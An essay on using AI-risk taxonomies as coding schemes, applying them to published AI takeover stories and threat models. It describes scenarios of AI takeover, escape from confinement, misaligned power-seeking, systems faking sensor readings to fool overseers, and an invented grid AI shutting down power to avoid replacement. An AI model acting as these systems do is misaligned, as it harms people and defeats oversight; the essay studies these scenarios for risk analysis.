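# Taxonomies of AI Risk as Coding Schemes for Scenarios

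## What it takes to turn a taxonomy into a coding scheme

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the harms that AI might cause. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites MIT FutureTech's count of at least 74 such frameworks. Some sort harms by subject, such as privacy or misinformation. Others sort them by how they come about, including how fast they happen, whose decision leads to them, whether they are intentional, and whether they result from one abrupt event or from smaller disruptions that build up. A few cover only AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions about the future.

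A taxonomy can be fairly loose when it is used for background reading or to check that a safety plan has not missed something obvious, but it must be more precise when it is used for counting. Suppose a researcher collects fifty published takeover stories and wants to know in how many a single AI system is responsible, or whether any describes a slow catastrophe that humans caused on purpose. The researcher must label each story under fixed rules and have some reason to think that a second reader would choose the same labels. A coding scheme is a set of variables, with defined levels and rules for assigning them, that makes it possible to turn texts into comparable data in this way.

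### From a list to a scheme

A list of AI risks might have four headings: privacy violations, cyberattacks, job losses and loss of human control. A story in which criminals break into a company's AI system, copy its customer records and lock the staff out fits at least two of these headings, perhaps three, and the list has no rule for choosing among them. Other fields have had the same trouble. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. Some presented plain lists as taxonomies, and 30 did not identify the method behind their categories.

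Social scientists call the systematic version of this work content analysis. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, wrote a plain manual for it, *Content Analysis*, for its staff in 1996. The manual's running example is an inquiry into whether anyone had censored *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the American military. The auditors had to settle several questions before they could start coding, and anyone who codes AI scenarios has to settle the same ones.

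They needed a unit of coding, the thing that receives one set of codes. They chose the news story, though it could have been a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole issue of the paper. They also needed variables, the questions that the coder answers about every unit. They chose the topic of the story and the image it gave of the military, because a skew in either might point to censorship. Finally, they needed levels, the permitted answers to each question. The levels for topic were AIDS, the Iran-contra affair, strategic weapons issues, the 1988 presidential campaign, and "other". The levels for image were negative, neutral, positive and "mixed".

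The scheme needs the levels "other" and "mixed" to cover every story. A story about baseball fits none of the four politically sensitive topics, and a story that praises the troops while attacking their commanders is both positive and negative. A level for whatever the named levels do not fit is called a residual category. GAO also advises against more than seven levels per variable in the final analysis but allows more during coding, since an analyst can merge levels afterwards but cannot split them without going back to the texts.

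The last requirement is a set of decision rules, the written instructions for cases where two readers might differ, which people tend to underrate. *An Overview of Content Analysis* (Stemler, 2001) points out that the people who build a scheme come to share unspoken meanings, so they agree with one another more often than outsiders with the same instructions would.

### Six invented scenarios

Suppose a researcher sorts short AI disaster scenarios by two variables. The first, cause, is "human" or "AI", depending on whose decision caused the harm. The second, onset, is "sudden" if most of the harm occurs within a month of the first event and "gradual" if it takes longer.

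| Scenario | Cause | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| A. A terrorist group designs a pathogen with an AI model and releases it. Millions die within three weeks. | Human | Sudden |
| B. An AI system that runs a power grid shuts it down overnight to stop engineers from replacing it. | AI | Sudden |
| C. A government uses AI surveillance to crush all opposition over ten years. | Human | Gradual |
| D. Trading systems at rival banks learn to collude and, over fifteen years, drain a country's pension funds. | AI | Gradual |
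| E. A manager orders an AI agent to cut a hospital's costs whatever happens to the patients. That night the agent turns off the ventilators. | Human and AI | Sudden |
| F. A solar storm destroys the data centers on which a country's hospitals depend. Patients die within days. | Neither | Sudden |

The levels of a variable are mutually exclusive when no unit fits more than one of them, and exhaustive when every unit in scope fits at least one. The levels of cause are neither, since scenario E fits two and scenario F fits none. The levels of onset are both for these six texts, because each text gives a duration and any duration is either within a month or longer. But a scenario that reads "AI systems gradually or suddenly displace human governments" could not be assigned to one level. A scheme for coding texts has to be exhaustive over what authors wrote down, and authors leave things out,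 so onset also needs a level such as "not stated".

Scenario F is easy to code with the residual level "other". Scenario E is harder because the researcher needs a rule for choosing between the AI and the manager. Under the rule "code whoever made the last decision before the harm", Scenario E is coded as AI, so AI causes three of the six disasters and humans cause two. If the rule is instead "code whoever first accepted the harm for the sake of a goal", the manager is the cause, so humans cause three and AI causes two. Both rules are defensible and give the same codes for A to D, but the choice between them determines whether AI or humans are reported as causing the most disasters.

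There are two other ways to code E. The researcher could code it as "other" along with F, which gives two scenarios each for "human", "AI" and "other". Anyone who sees only the totals then won't know that "other" holds one scenario with too many causes and one with no cause of the right kind. Or the researcher could add a level called "both". That keeps E and F separate, though coders may overuse it, since nearly every AI disaster has a human somewhere among its causes.

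Categories can also overlap when some are more general than others. Stemler imagines a scheme that sorts school courses into mathematics, science, literature, biology and calculus. Every biology course is also a science course, and a foreign language course fits nowhere. Risk lists are prone to this kind of overlap, for example when they list "misuse" and "cyberattacks" as separate categories even though misuse includes cyberattacks.

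Two coders who work independently can find out whether the rules are good enough. The share of units on which they agree flatters them, because they would agree on some by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Stemler's worked example, two raters agree on 72% of units, where chance would give 43%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 0.51, which counts as only "moderate" on a common benchmark. A rule can produce high agreement and still be wrong. For example, two coders could apply the "last decision" rule to scenario E with perfect consistency and still miss what a reader wanted to know about the manager.

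### Risk categories, scenarios and whole futures

The table above codes scenarios. Much of the AI risk literature codes something smaller, and some of the most interesting questions concern something larger.

A risk category, such as "privacy risks", names a type of harm or hazard without specifying a sequence of events, so one category can cover many different sequences. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for auditors of AI systems, makes this explicit by separating each risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can appear. It lists four mechanisms for the single risk of sensitive information leakage, including disclosure and memorization. Who causes a privacy risk depends on the scenario, so a coder classifying the whole category by cause will often have to choose "other", even if four scenarios within it might each have had a definite answer.

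A scenario is a described sequence of events leading to an outcome. In risk analysis the idea goes back to *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which treats a risk as a list of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) follows this approach and uses a scenario to answer the question of what can happen, and "specifically, what can go wrong". A collection of such scenarios contains only bad outcomes because the analysts looked only for those.

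Researchers who study the future use the word "scenario" more broadly. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed the field's definitions and concluded that scenarios are plausible narratives about the future that come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a 2014 glossary entry reproduced on the energy modelling wiki openmod, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions. A scenario in this sense doesn't have to involve anything going wrong. It comes close to a whole future, meaning a description of how the world turns out, including good, mixed and uneventful outcomes.

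Codes made for one of these units may not carry over to another. Imagine a whole future in which scenario A happens, the survivors bring dangerous biology under control, and their grandchildren live well until scenario D empties their pensions. The variable "cause" has one clear value for A and a different one for D, but no clear value for the whole future. Now imagine a future in which AI brings long lives and no disasters. There is no harm whose cause could be coded, so a coder using the scheme would have to file this future under "other", along with the solar storm. All good futures would get that same code, however much they differed.

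Counts also depend on the unit. The future with both disasters counts as one future, two scenarios, and perhaps five or six risk categories. If 40% of risk categories are attributed to AI, we therefore can't infer what share of scenarios are, let alone what share of futures. Whole futures are also hard to code reliably, because they tend to fill long texts and GAO warns that coding whole texts is almost always unreliable. Its own auditors coded whole news stories, but a news story is short and usually has one subject.

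Researchers can sometimes convert one kind of unit into another before coding. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of risks from AI agents at work, combined 8,356 generated risk scenarios with 11 documented agent failures and 222 incidents from public databases, rewriting the failures and incidents in the same format as the scenarios. The researchers then matched each item to the closest category in an existing taxonomy, set aside those with no suitable match, and used recurring themes among the unmatched items to extend the taxonomy. The conversion makes the items easier to compare, but it also means that some of what the coders read was the researchers' own retelling. Matching to the closest category will also tend to keep the number of unmatched items low, since a poor fit can still be the closest one. The design is attractive because it uses the unmatched items as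 evidence about the scheme, while many studies would simply report how many there were.

### What makes a taxonomy good

Nickerson and colleagues' formal definition of a taxonomy matches the requirements of a coding scheme almost exactly. They define a taxonomy as a set of n dimensions. Dimension i has kᵢ characteristics, at least two, which are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. In a coding scheme, the dimensions are variables and the characteristics are their levels. A cell is one combination of levels across all variables, so there are k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ cells. The invented scheme has 2 × 2 = 4 cells, or 6 once "other" is added as a level of cause. Seven variables with three levels each would give 2,187 cells, far more than the number of published AI scenarios.

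A taxonomy can satisfy this definition and still be useless, so Nickerson and colleagues add five criteria. It should be concise, with few enough dimensions and levels for a person to keep in mind; they suggest seven dimensions, plus or minus two, as a possible guide. It should also be robust, by which they mean that it separates the objects well enough to be of interest. These two criteria conflict, because a taxonomy with only cause and onset as dimensions is easy to remember but puts the pathogen in scenario A in the same cell as any other sudden, human-made disaster.

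A good taxonomy should also be comprehensive, which can mean either that it can classify every known object in its domain or that it includes every important dimension of those objects. Adding an "other" category easily achieves the first but doesn't help with the second. The taxonomy should be extendible, so that people can add new dimensions and levels when new kinds of object appear. It should also be explanatory, so that knowing an object's place in it helps a reader understand the object without a full description. Nickerson and colleagues consider all five qualities necessary but not sufficient. They concede that the ultimate test may be whether other people use the taxonomy.

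Under one of their more technical conditions, a researcher who finds a level with no objects in it should either find an object that belongs there or delete the level. This is sensible for tidying a classification of existing things, but it could be self-defeating for someone looking for futures that nobody has described, because the deleted level may be the one that writers have overlooked.

AI risk taxonomies generally fall short of the best practice set out in the 2013 paper, according to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT FutureTech review that gathered risks from 65 documents into one database. The taxonomies lack mutual exclusivity, exhaustiveness or parsimony, are static or rest on ad hoc criteria, and tend to describe where they should explain. Some individual taxonomies surely deserve a better verdict, but details in the review support the general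 one. Of the 65 documents, 25 did not explicitly describe their methodology in any detail, and only eight explicitly defined risk.

One exception is *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which classifies the people who might misuse AI models that anyone can download. It has six dimensions with 29 levels in total, and it assesses its own taxonomy against each of the five criteria. An argument that a scheme is robust is weaker evidence than two outside coders independently classifying the same cases the same way, but it does let readers see what the taxonomy was meant to achieve and check whether it does.

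Overlapping categories cause more trouble when a taxonomy is used for counting than when it is used as a checklist. If "misuse" and "cyberattacks" overlap, a company working through a checklist will merely consider the same danger twice. A researcher counting scenarios will either count the same one twice or assign it to one category by a rule that readers don't see.

### Four questions for any scheme

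Published schemes do not always set out these choices in one place, but four questions bring most of them to light.

1. What is its unit? A percentage of risk categories and a percentage of scenarios can look identical in a table.
2. Which variables does it record? Coders cannot recover afterwards a difference that no variable captured, such as the one between a pathogen and a blackout in the invented scheme.
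3. What falls into the residual category? Its size matters, and so does whether it mixes units that fit several levels with units that fit none, or with texts that were too vague to code.
4. What do the researchers exclude before coding starts? Slattery and colleagues, for instance, left 222 of their 1,612 extracted risks out of their coding by cause, 135 for want of information and 87 because they did not fit the definition of risk. Units removed at this stage appear in no cell at all, not even under "other", and a study that admits only stories of harm has removed every good future before the first coder sits down.

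## Coding AI takeover stories by speed, number of systems and type of misalignment

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) coded seven well-known stories in which AI systems end up controlling the future. Most writing of this kind had appeared only in blog posts, and Clarke and Martin had found it hard to tell how the stories related to one another. They coded individual scenarios, which avoids the problems of coding broad risk categories, and their scheme is small enough to check by hand.

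Their definition of AI takeover, given earlier, depends on who ends up making the big decisions. A takeover doesn't have to be fast or kill anyone, so a story in which people slowly hand control to machines and live on can qualify. A nuclear war that humans fight with AI weapons doesn't qualify, and neither does a future in which AI systems are powerful but people still get what they want.

### The three variables and the seven stories

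In Clarke and Martin's scheme, speed means the speed of AI progress. A story is fast if AI capabilities jump within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest, and slow if they grow step by step. The second variable, uni/multipolarity, is whether one system takes over or many do. Alignment covers the goals the systems pursue and how they came to have them.

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on an objective function, a measure of how good its behavior is. Outer misalignment occurs when the function rewards the wrong thing. For example, a policing system trained to reduce reported crimes may learn to stop people from reporting them. Inner misalignment occurs when the system ends up with a different goal from the one the function rewards. Gaining influence helps with many training tasks, so training may favor systems that seek influence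 for its own sake. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to care about many other things.

A story could contain both outer and inner misalignment. Clarke and Martin in effect code such a story as inner, because they don't think the quality of the objective function is crucial once the systems have learned an unrelated goal.

The table gives their codes. Brain-in-a-box has two rows because they describe two versions of it.

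| Story | What happens | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box, outer version | One system rapidly outstrips humans at every task and pursues a badly chosen objective, such as maximizing production. | Fast | One | Outer |
| Brain-in-a-box, inner version | The same, but the system pursues an arbitrary goal that arose during training. | Fast | One | Inner |
| Flash economy | Several systems become superintelligent within months, divide up the Earth and run its industries until humans can no longer survive. | Fast | Many | Outer |
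| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems pursue measurable stand-ins for human goals, and humans gradually lose influence. | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Systems make the world look good to human judges, in the end by controlling the sensors. | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Systems maximize output and use up what humans need to live. | Slow | Many | Outer |
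| What failure looks like, part 2 | Systems that want influence behave well until a crisis, after which humans cannot get rid of them. | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | One of many systems pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats all opposition. | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Paul Christiano wrote three of these stories, Andrew Critch two and Daniel Kokotajlo one. Brain-in-a-box is the story most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Any general conclusions about takeover stories drawn from the scheme are therefore based on the work of four writers.

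The speed of AI progress in a story can differ from the speed of its catastrophe. In the Flash economy, progress is fast, but the catastrophe is slow: people's first year with the new systems seems wonderful, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out gradually afterwards. In part 2 of "What failure looks like", progress is slow, but the end may come as a rapid cascade of failures in automated systems. Coders therefore need a separate variable to record whether a catastrophe is abrupt or builds up from smaller disruptions, which is how Kasirzadeh (2024) separates decisive from accumulative risk.

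### Counting the cells

The three variables have two levels each, which gives eight cells. The soft takeoff story covers two of them, because its winning system could have either type of misalignment. Counted this way, the stories fill seven cells. The empty cell is a fast takeover by many systems with inner misalignment.

Three of the stories are slow, multipolar and outer-misaligned, so they share a cell. Clarke and Martin can still say that their variables separate all seven stories because they treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. They picture the objective function as a window onto the world, made of human feedback and figures such as GDP. Training favors systems that make the view look good. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", the window is so large and clear that systems can't easily wipe people out without spoiling the view, and Clarke and Martin put the chance that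 some humans are left alone at perhaps 50:50. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", the view is easier to fake, and the systems eventually kill or disempower everyone. In the Production Web, human approval isn't part of the objective, and extinction is the only likely outcome.

This makes the variable explanatory in Nickerson and colleagues' sense, since a reader who knows the degree of misalignment can guess a good deal about the ending. But no rule separates one degree from the next, so a coder would have to place a new story by comparing it with these three.

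Treating the three degrees as separate levels, with inner misalignment as a fourth, doubles the number of cells to 16. The number of empty cells then depends on two choices unrelated to the content of the stories.

| Levels of misalignment | Treatment of Soft takeoff | Cells | Filled | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, inner | Counts under both | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Outer, inner | Set aside as "not stated" | 8 | 5 | 3 |
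| Three degrees of outer, inner | Counts under all four | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Three degrees of outer, inner | Set aside as "not stated" | 16 | 7 | 9 |

No story falls in the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell on any count, though such a story seems possible. A writer could easily create one by giving the systems in the Flash economy arbitrary goals instead of production targets.

### Social and economic characteristics

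Martin's follow-up post, written with Clarke's help, starts from a difference between fast and slow stories. If an AI system takes over almost at once, nobody has time to react, but if the takeover lasts years, the writer has to explain why people kept deploying dangerous systems. The post therefore codes the same stories on the human decisions each one requires and on three other characteristics. Competitive pressure is the strength of the incentives to deploy AI despite its dangers. Takeover capability is how powerful the systems must be to take over. The "hackability" of alignment is how far developers can correct misbehavior with incremental fixes such as better oversight or altered rewards.

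| Story | Competitive pressure | Capability needed to take over | How far patching works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Possibly a race beforehand | Enough to win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time |
| Flash economy | Enough for initial deployment | Enough to win from a strong position | Perhaps fairly far, but there is little time |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Incentives to keep deploying, some pressure to fix small errors | None | Moderately |
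| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Incentives to keep deploying, significant pressure to fix small errors | Enough to win from a strong position | Less than in part 1 |
| Production Web | Strong incentives, no real pressure to fix small errors | Enough to win from a strong position | About as far as in part 1 |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Strong incentives | Enough to win after something weakens society | Not far |
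| Soft takeoff | A race | Enough to win with the leading project's resources | Not far enough for the leading project |

The most dangerous level of the patching variable is the middle one, where each fix works for a while and people hand over more decisions, until the systems become too capable for the fixes to hold. If fixes always work, there is no disaster, and if they never work, a string of visible accidents may persuade people to stop. Scoring these levels from one to five and averaging them would therefore give a meaningless result.

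Some levels are also defined only by comparison with other stories, such as "less than in part 1", and the two researchers don't apply them consistently. The follow-up's table rates patching in the Production Web the same as in part 1 of What failure looks like, but its text likens it to Another (outer) alignment failure story, where patching works less well. Competitive pressure is also coded inconsistently. In the original post, Another (outer) alignment failure story needs somewhat more pressure than part 1, or else faster AI progress, to explain why nobody acts on the warning signs. In the follow-up, it assumes less pressure than part 1 because society puts more effort into fixes. Both readings are reasonable, but outside coders will need much firmer rules if the people who devised the variable can order the same two stories in opposite ways.

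Even the meaning of "takeover" changes. Part 1 counts as a takeover under the original definition, but the follow-up's table describes it as loss of control "without takeover" because the systems never seize anything.

### Would the three variables separate an eighth story?

Clarke and Martin claim only that speed, polarity and alignment are sufficient to distinguish the stories they discuss. They already knew those stories when they chose the variables, so this is weak evidence that the variables would distinguish new ones. The follow-up can serve as a test because it contains four new stories, made by varying the social and technical characteristics.

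- **Takeover by narrow AI.** One system has a single very good trick, such as manipulation or hacking, and uses it to subvert everyone else. It gets the same codes as Soft takeoff.
- **Compounding disasters.** Early AI systems do so much damage that society is too weak to resist later ones. The codes match Another (outer) alignment failure story.
- **Failed Production Web.** AI systems in different markets defraud and then physically attack one another, and humans die as a side effect. Depending on the cause, the codes match either the Production Web or part 2 of What failure looks like.
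- **Automated war.** Military AI systems pursue their operators' goals well but misjudge one another and their chances of winning, and commit themselves to destructive wars. The follow-up describes them as both outer and inner aligned when they are built, so neither level fits. A coder might point to their later refusal to stand down, but would have to invent a level for it.

Three of the four new stories fall in cells that were already occupied, and the fourth does not fit properly in any cell, so the empty cell remains empty. The variables were sufficient for the first seven stories but not for these four.

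The original post describes other variables that would help, including agency (whether AI systems have large-scale goals and can carry out long-term plans by themselves) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). All seven stories involve highly agentic and general systems, so neither variable could separate those seven, but generality does distinguish the narrow AI story from Soft takeoff. The post also lists competitive pressure, how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the AI systems are to one another, and whether they coordinate or fight. That last variable would distinguish the Failed Production Web. Clarke and Martin thought similarity and coordination were important but did not code them.

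They may also have misread some of their sources. They warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and asked for corrections. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI they had treated as an elaboration of part 2 of "What failure looks like", replied that his analysis was meant to cover basically all of these situations, whether fast or slow, unipolar or multipolar, outer or inner. His report should have been coded "not stated" on all three variables. This kind of error isn't surprising, because coders who are looking for distinctions tend to read them into texts.

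### How much probability lies outside the list

A count of cells doesn't show how likely the missing stories are. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) collected some evidence on that in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or "other scenarios", had caused it.

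The five scenarios were "Superintelligence", which is essentially brain-in-a-box; the two parts of "What failure looks like"; a war between humans that AI made worse; and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. On average, respondents gave 16% to Superintelligence, 18% to part 1, 16% to part 2, 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to other scenarios. The medians are lower, between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for other scenarios. The means are the better guide to coverage because, unlike the medians, they add up to about 100%.

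So the five-item list missed about a quarter of the probability. A scheme for takeover stories misses more because it excludes war and misuse by definition. The survey's three takeover scenarios account for about half of the probability. Clarke and Martin's other four stories may add to that share, since a few respondents used "other" for what they described as variations on the named scenarios. Clarke and Martin estimate that their stories cover between 50% and 75%, probably nearer 50%. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, a companion report, covers part of the remainder.

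These figures are rough. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad. In reply to a reader, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett confirmed that it included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had one been built. They conceded that respondents may not have understood this, and that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

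The weight on "other" also measures what respondents believed, not how many stories exist. Someone might put 25% there with a specific danger in mind, or because the future is usually stranger than a list of five scenarios. Some respondents described what they meant, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. This may be the survey's most useful result for someone looking for gaps, because it is direct evidence that researchers had thought of futures that no collection of published stories could include. But the evidence is about 2020, and some of those scenarios may have been published since.

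### Sotala's routes to catastrophe

Kaj Sotala had already tried to loosen the hold of the single famous story. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that catastrophe could come by any of several routes, and that people who concentrate on one will overlook the others. The scheme has five variables:

1. The AI's strategic advantage is either decisive, meaning enough for complete world domination, or major, meaning enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.
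2. The capability threshold for turning against humans runs from very low to very high.
3. The source of capability is a takeoff by an individual AI, a collective takeoff, a few crucial capabilities such as biological or cyber warfare, or a gradual shift of power.
4. The AI gains autonomy by escaping, by voluntary release, or by remaining confined while people follow its advice anyway.
5. The number of AIs is one or several.

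If the threshold is coded as either low or high, there are 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 cells. Sotala also subdivides the sources of capability and the ways to autonomy into nine options each, and using those raises the total to 648. The post illustrates four combinations. Most of the rest are empty only because nobody has written scenarios for them, and some may not make sense. The options are also not always exclusive. Sotala's earlier *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) notes that an AI could gain power gradually and then find a way to become far more powerful suddenly, so a coder needs either a rule for choosing the main route or permission to select several.

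Sotala's variables record details that Clarke and Martin's cannot. In one of the four examples, Google follows the guidance of an AI adviser until the company dominates the world, and the adviser never escapes. Clarke and Martin's scheme would code this as a takeover by one system, and the other variables would probably have to be "not stated". In another example, many weak AIs rebel early because each fears that a stronger one will take over first. They do catastrophic damage before humans contain them, but this isn't a takeover in Clarke and Martin's sense, so the story would be left out of their table. However, Sotala has no variable for the type of misalignment, so the two versions of brain-in-a-box would get identical codes.

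### The DeepMind review

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2022) focuses more on what goes wrong technically. It examines published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe, and an accompanying post sorts these accounts by two variables.

Threat models can be coded by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The technical cause can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. Specification gaming means that developers gave the system bad feedback on its training data, so it learned to do what they rewarded instead of what they wanted. Goal misgeneralization means that the system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training data. The path to catastrophe is either misaligned power-seeking, where a system acquires power because power helps with almost any goal, or harmful interaction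 among many systems that society depends on and can't easily switch off.

That gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells. Five of the threat models, including Carlsmith's and part 2 of "What failure looks like", fall in the cell that combines both causes with power-seeking. The researchers found no example of harmful interaction that involved goal misgeneralization, alone or combined with specification gaming, so they put question marks in those two cells and invited others to fill them.

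Clarke and Martin code part 2 of *What failure looks like* as many systems with inner misalignment, which is close to goal misgeneralization. This cell of their table is therefore close to the gap in the DeepMind researchers' scheme. The DeepMind researchers code the story differently because they expect many AI systems in any realistic story, so they choose the path by whether interactions between the systems cause the harm. In part 2, they think the systems' pursuit of power causes it. The two teams thus disagree about the rule for coding a story as "multiple".

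The DeepMind researchers admit a flaw in their rule for specification gaming. They count feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Almost any real training run would therefore qualify as specification gaming, because a single bad rating among a huge number is enough, even if it made no difference.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023), written during an internship at EffiSciences, recoded many of the same threat models and disagreed with DeepMind about some of the causes. It classifies the model by Cohen and colleagues as closer to goal misgeneralization, whereas DeepMind classifies it as specification gaming, and it questions DeepMind's reading of Carlsmith. One person did the recoding after seeing DeepMind's answers, so the comparison can't give a meaningful kappa, but it does suggest where independent coders would diverge. The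 cheat sheet also notes a problem with the spreadsheet's fixed options. Cohen's model doesn't require a powerful AI, but the cell reads as though the cause of the AI's power were unclear. Most schemes for coding takeover stories would benefit from separate options for "not needed" and "not stated".

### What has changed since 2021

The number of systems has become harder to code. In the older stories, an AI was a distinct thing that somebody finished building and then released. In AI 2027, a detailed forecast in story form, the leading company updates its models so often that it is misleading to say it "finishes training" one. Companies also run many copies of a single model, which may work together or separately. If ten thousand copies of one model seize power, a coder could record one system or ten thousand, and Clarke and Martin give no rule. A coder should probably now start with how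 similar the systems are, which Clarke and Martin left uncoded. The Centre for Future Generations instead places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Concentration is easier to judge from a text than the number of systems, but it measures the developers, and one developer can lose control of many AIs. The Centre calls its placements approximate.

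Clarke and Martin call a story fast if capabilities grow much faster than past progress would suggest, so the baseline for speed changes over time. A jump that looked sudden in 2021 may now look like the trend continuing. Coders could address this by defining "fast" by a fixed period, such as a year from human-level AI research to superintelligence, or by recording the date of the trend line they used.

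Generality is harder to code as a yes or no in AI 2027 than in older stories. The first important system in AI 2027 is good at many things and great at helping with AI research, so it is neither narrow, like the system in the follow-up post, nor excellent at everything. Competitive pressure is easier to code in a story like this, because the company is openly racing both China and its American rivals. Older stories often left readers to infer the pressure from the fact that nobody stopped.

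In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, describes the case for misalignment through specification gaming as strong, with more than 70 documented examples, and the case for misalignment through goal misgeneralization as weaker. Coders therefore have plenty of real cases against which to check the specification gaming label. Language models are harder to code, because Krakovna thinks it is a judgment call whether some of their failures are specification gaming or incompetence. Deception is even harder to classify. A model may mislead people because human raters rewarded misleading answers, which points to outer misalignment, or because it has acquired its own goal and expects people to interfere, which points to inner misalignment. The transcript could be the same in both cases, so a coder should record a type only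 where the writer of the story states the cause.

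## Coding whether catastrophe is sudden or cumulative

Clarke and Martin's scheme has no variable for how fast a catastrophe arrives. For that, many researchers have borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" paths to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh meant the distinction as a claim about causes, and it needs some adapting before anyone can code with it.

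### The two hypotheses

The decisive hypothesis holds that existential risks from superintelligent AI would be abrupt, large-scale events. Kasirzadeh considers this the conventional view and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, not a combination of events that are bad in sum. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips.

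Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions include disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social risks. None of them would threaten humanity alone.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes the two paths using systems analysis, which treats the world as a network of subsystems such as the economy, politics and the military. She compares the paths on three features.

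| Feature | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linearity (small changes can have outsized effects) | One AI's actions cascade rapidly through all of society | Local harms grow and combine until they pass a threshold |
| Connectedness | The AI can reach every critical infrastructure | Only some subsystems depend on AI, and trouble spreads from them |
| Feedback loops | They run one way and reinforce the AI's goals | They run in many directions between AI systems and society |

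Her example is the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. In a highly automated near future, people can barely tell deepfakes from real footage. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and deceptive financial products make markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets and set off riots, and people who no longer trust the media or their institutions can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

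Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile two groups who often treat their concerns as unrelated. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said his worries about extinction were different from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. If present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, work to limit surveillance or disinformation also reduces existential risk. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses this argument to bring labor into AI safety, arguing that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could destabilize society.

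The reconciliation favors one side, because it treats present harms as more important when they are linked to extinction, and many people who study those harms think they matter enough without that link. It also depends on the accumulative path being reasonably likely. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think this path less plausible than the decisive one, but that isn't evidence that it is likely, and she leaves the supporting simulations to future work.

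### Four questions in one variable

If a coder turns the distinction into a variable with two levels, decisive and accumulative, the levels are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be other kinds of path. A story with a long decline and a violent finish can also fit both levels, because the decisive hypothesis describes how a story ends, while the accumulative hypothesis mostly describes what happens before the end.

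The variable also combines at least four questions that a coder could answer separately.

**How fast does the harm unfold?** *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines fast as minutes to a couple of weeks and slow as months to years. These cut-offs are usable, although a disaster that lasts five weeks falls between them. The paper breaks a fast AI takeoff into six conditions, several of which concern speed, including how quickly an AI acquires the knowledge it lacks and how quickly it turns that knowledge into control. An AI could spend years on laboratory experiments and then take control in an hour, so a coder has to specify which period is being timed. One option is to measure from the first serious harm to the point where recovery becomes impossible.

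Whether a catastrophe counts as sudden or cumulative can also depend on the level of analysis. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that disruptions can seem abrupt to states and organizations while reflecting long-standing contradictions in humanity as a whole. A coder should choose one level and use it throughout.

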